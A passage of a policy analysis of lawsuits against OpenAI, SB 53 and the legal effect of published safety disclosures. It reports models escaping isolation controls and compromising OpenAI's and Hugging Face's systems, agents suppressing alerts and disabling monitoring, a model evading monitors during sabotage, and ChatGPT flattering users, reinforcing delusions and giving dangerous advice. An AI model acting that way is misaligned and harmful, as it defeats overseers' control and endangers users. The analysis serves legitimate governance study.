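Other officials began asking questions without relying on an SB 53 report. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's "inability or unwillingness" to keep its products safe. In October, eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, including six whose attorneys general had signed the letter.

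### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that OpenAI nevertheless ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies.

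In a report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The dispute is over whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack and whether its assurances misled people. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July.

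The complaint's introduction relies on OpenAI's general assurances about safeguards and mentions neither system cards nor SB 53. But Bonta does use other OpenAI publications as evidence of danger, though OpenAI presents such publications as evidence of openness. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cites OpenAI research, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

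The dispute over information matters as much as the dispute over the attack. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, even an attorney general with a subpoena could not quickly get the records needed to judge a company's public statements. But Bonta can ask a judge to intervene, which neither the Midas Project nor a reader of a system card could do.

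California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and return the money and profits it gained from them. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts one for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would come to $400,000, which OpenAI could easily pay, but they could be far higher if the count is based on how many people saw a misleading statement. The order to change its practices may matter most, because a judge could enforce it without waiting for the legislature to amend SB 53.

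Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other private advocacy organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the same unfair competition law. They want a court order and describe incidents at more than one company, so OpenAI would have little basis for claiming that their case singles it out.

### Ten suits, two kinds of harm

The earlier state suits concern harm to ordinary users of ChatGPT, which SB 53 barely covers. On 14 October the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate cases in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), their main allegations are that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate human compassion, and that the chatbot sometimes reinforced delusions, gave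 dangerous medical advice or encouraged people to harm themselves. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose risks it knew about.

The suits allege that OpenAI told people too little and that what it did tell them was misleading. Iowa, for instance, accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings about ChatGPT or restrict its use, particularly by minors (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). Iowa's petition draws on private cases, including one brought by parents who say the chatbot told their teenage son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. Neither news report mentions any use of system cards. Their absence from the suits would not be surprising, since parents are more likely to have seen an advertisement or a public promise about safety than a table of test results.

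OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. Those measures might help its defence, but they don't show what the company knew and said before introducing them.

The October suits followed one from Florida in June. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI pursued growth "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT", and wants to hold Altman personally liable. According to PPC Land (2026), Florida claims fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and public nuisance, among other things, and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation. The eight October suits ask for penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some go well beyond correcting a misleading statement and ask for limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values.

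State consumer cases can have large consequences even without a trial. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the October suits. That is far more than SB 53's penalties are likely to reach, but the settlement involved a social media company and does not indicate how a court would judge ChatGPT.

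### What a published limitation can do in court

A limitation that a developer publishes can support either its own defence or an injured person's claim. One such limitation is the finding that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. Suppose a software firm gives Astra access to its customer database and relies on similar monitoring. An intruder tells Astra to delete records, the monitor misses it, and the firm sues OpenAI.

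OpenAI could argue that it had warned the firm in the card not to rely on monitoring alone. This argument might work against a firm whose engineers read such documents, but it would be much less convincing against a teenager who had used ChatGPT on a phone, because a warning has to reach the person who needs it and be clear enough to act on. Users who sue over injuries often argue that they received no such warning. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, includes claims of failure to warn under both negligence and strict product liability. A sentence deep inside a system card would probably not defeat such a claim, just as a correct web page did not protect Air Canada from liability in Moffatt's case.

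The firm could use the same finding to prove that OpenAI knew about the weakness by 3 September 2026, when it published the card. Bonta argues similarly that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous". Knowing about a risk does not by itself make a company negligent, since almost every product carries some risk. OpenAI could point out that it added extra monitoring to Astra at considerable cost. A company is in the worst position if it documented a serious fault and did nothing about it.

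A published statement can also turn out to be false. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that it monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. A firm suing OpenAI could ask for its logs, and if a tenth of that activity had gone unmonitored, the statement would be false. The firm would find it much harder to disprove OpenAI's claim that it "significantly strengthened" its protections. A court could treat a false statement as a deceptive business practice or a misrepresentation, depending on the law and on who relied on it.

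### The incentive to write vaguely

Precise statements are easier to use against a company than vague ones. If a model card gives the rate at which a model produces dangerous medical advice, an injured patient's lawyer can quote the figure, but must find it elsewhere if the card only states that the model "may make mistakes". This adds to developers' existing legal and commercial reasons for secrecy, and it affects promises about future conduct as well as test results.

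An earlier accusation against OpenAI shows how vague wording makes promises harder to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reports. In the model's safety report, OpenAI had explained that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred together with an ability to act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but outsiders can't easily hold a company to an unclear promise if the company can explain what it means just when it would otherwise have to keep it.

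The Frontier Governance Framework also leaves OpenAI free not to consult outside experts, since it says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". Experts may not be available for every release, but OpenAI could promise either to consult them before every release that reaches a new tier or to publish its reason for not doing so. Readers could then check whether it had kept the promise.

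A vague model card protects a company less than it may seem to. An attorney general can demand internal test results, and a plaintiff can usually obtain relevant documents during a lawsuit. If those documents show that the company knew a precise failure rate and published only a general warning, the vague card becomes evidence of concealment. This gives companies some reason to be candid, but only if they expect someone to sue and find the right document. It might also encourage a company not to run the test, which would be worse for users than a vague card.

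Legislators could respond by requiring minimum content, such as the same kinds of failure rate from every developer, so that a company could not avoid reporting the figures by skipping the tests. This is currently difficult for severe risks. Commenting on a policy blueprint from OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that comparable transparency reports and outside audits depend on methods that do not yet exist, including ways to measure loss of control. The objection is much weaker for everyday errors, which developers already know how to count. A law could also require companies to state their own conclusion about loss of control even before everyone agrees on how to measure it.

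Confidential reports to a regulator would protect information that could help attackers or competitors. They might also make companies more candid, because private litigants could not immediately use the reports as evidence. But users would not see the warnings, so they would depend on the regulator to read the reports and act on them. If Bonta's account of the redacted messages is accurate, confidentiality also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Confidential reporting seems most suitable for the details of a security failure, with a short public notice of the failure and whether the company has fixed it.

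Penalties for omission could change the calculation directly if they were large enough. Suppose that publishing a bad test result would add $20 million to a company's expected legal costs, and that the state would discover an omission half the time. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine for hiding the result would be $500,000, so the company would save $19.5 million by hiding it. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to make publishing cheaper, leaving aside any further damages if the result later came out in court. SB 53's penalty for a single violation is far below that, while the EU's limit of 3 per cent of annual turnover would exceed it for any company with turnover above about $1.3 billion.
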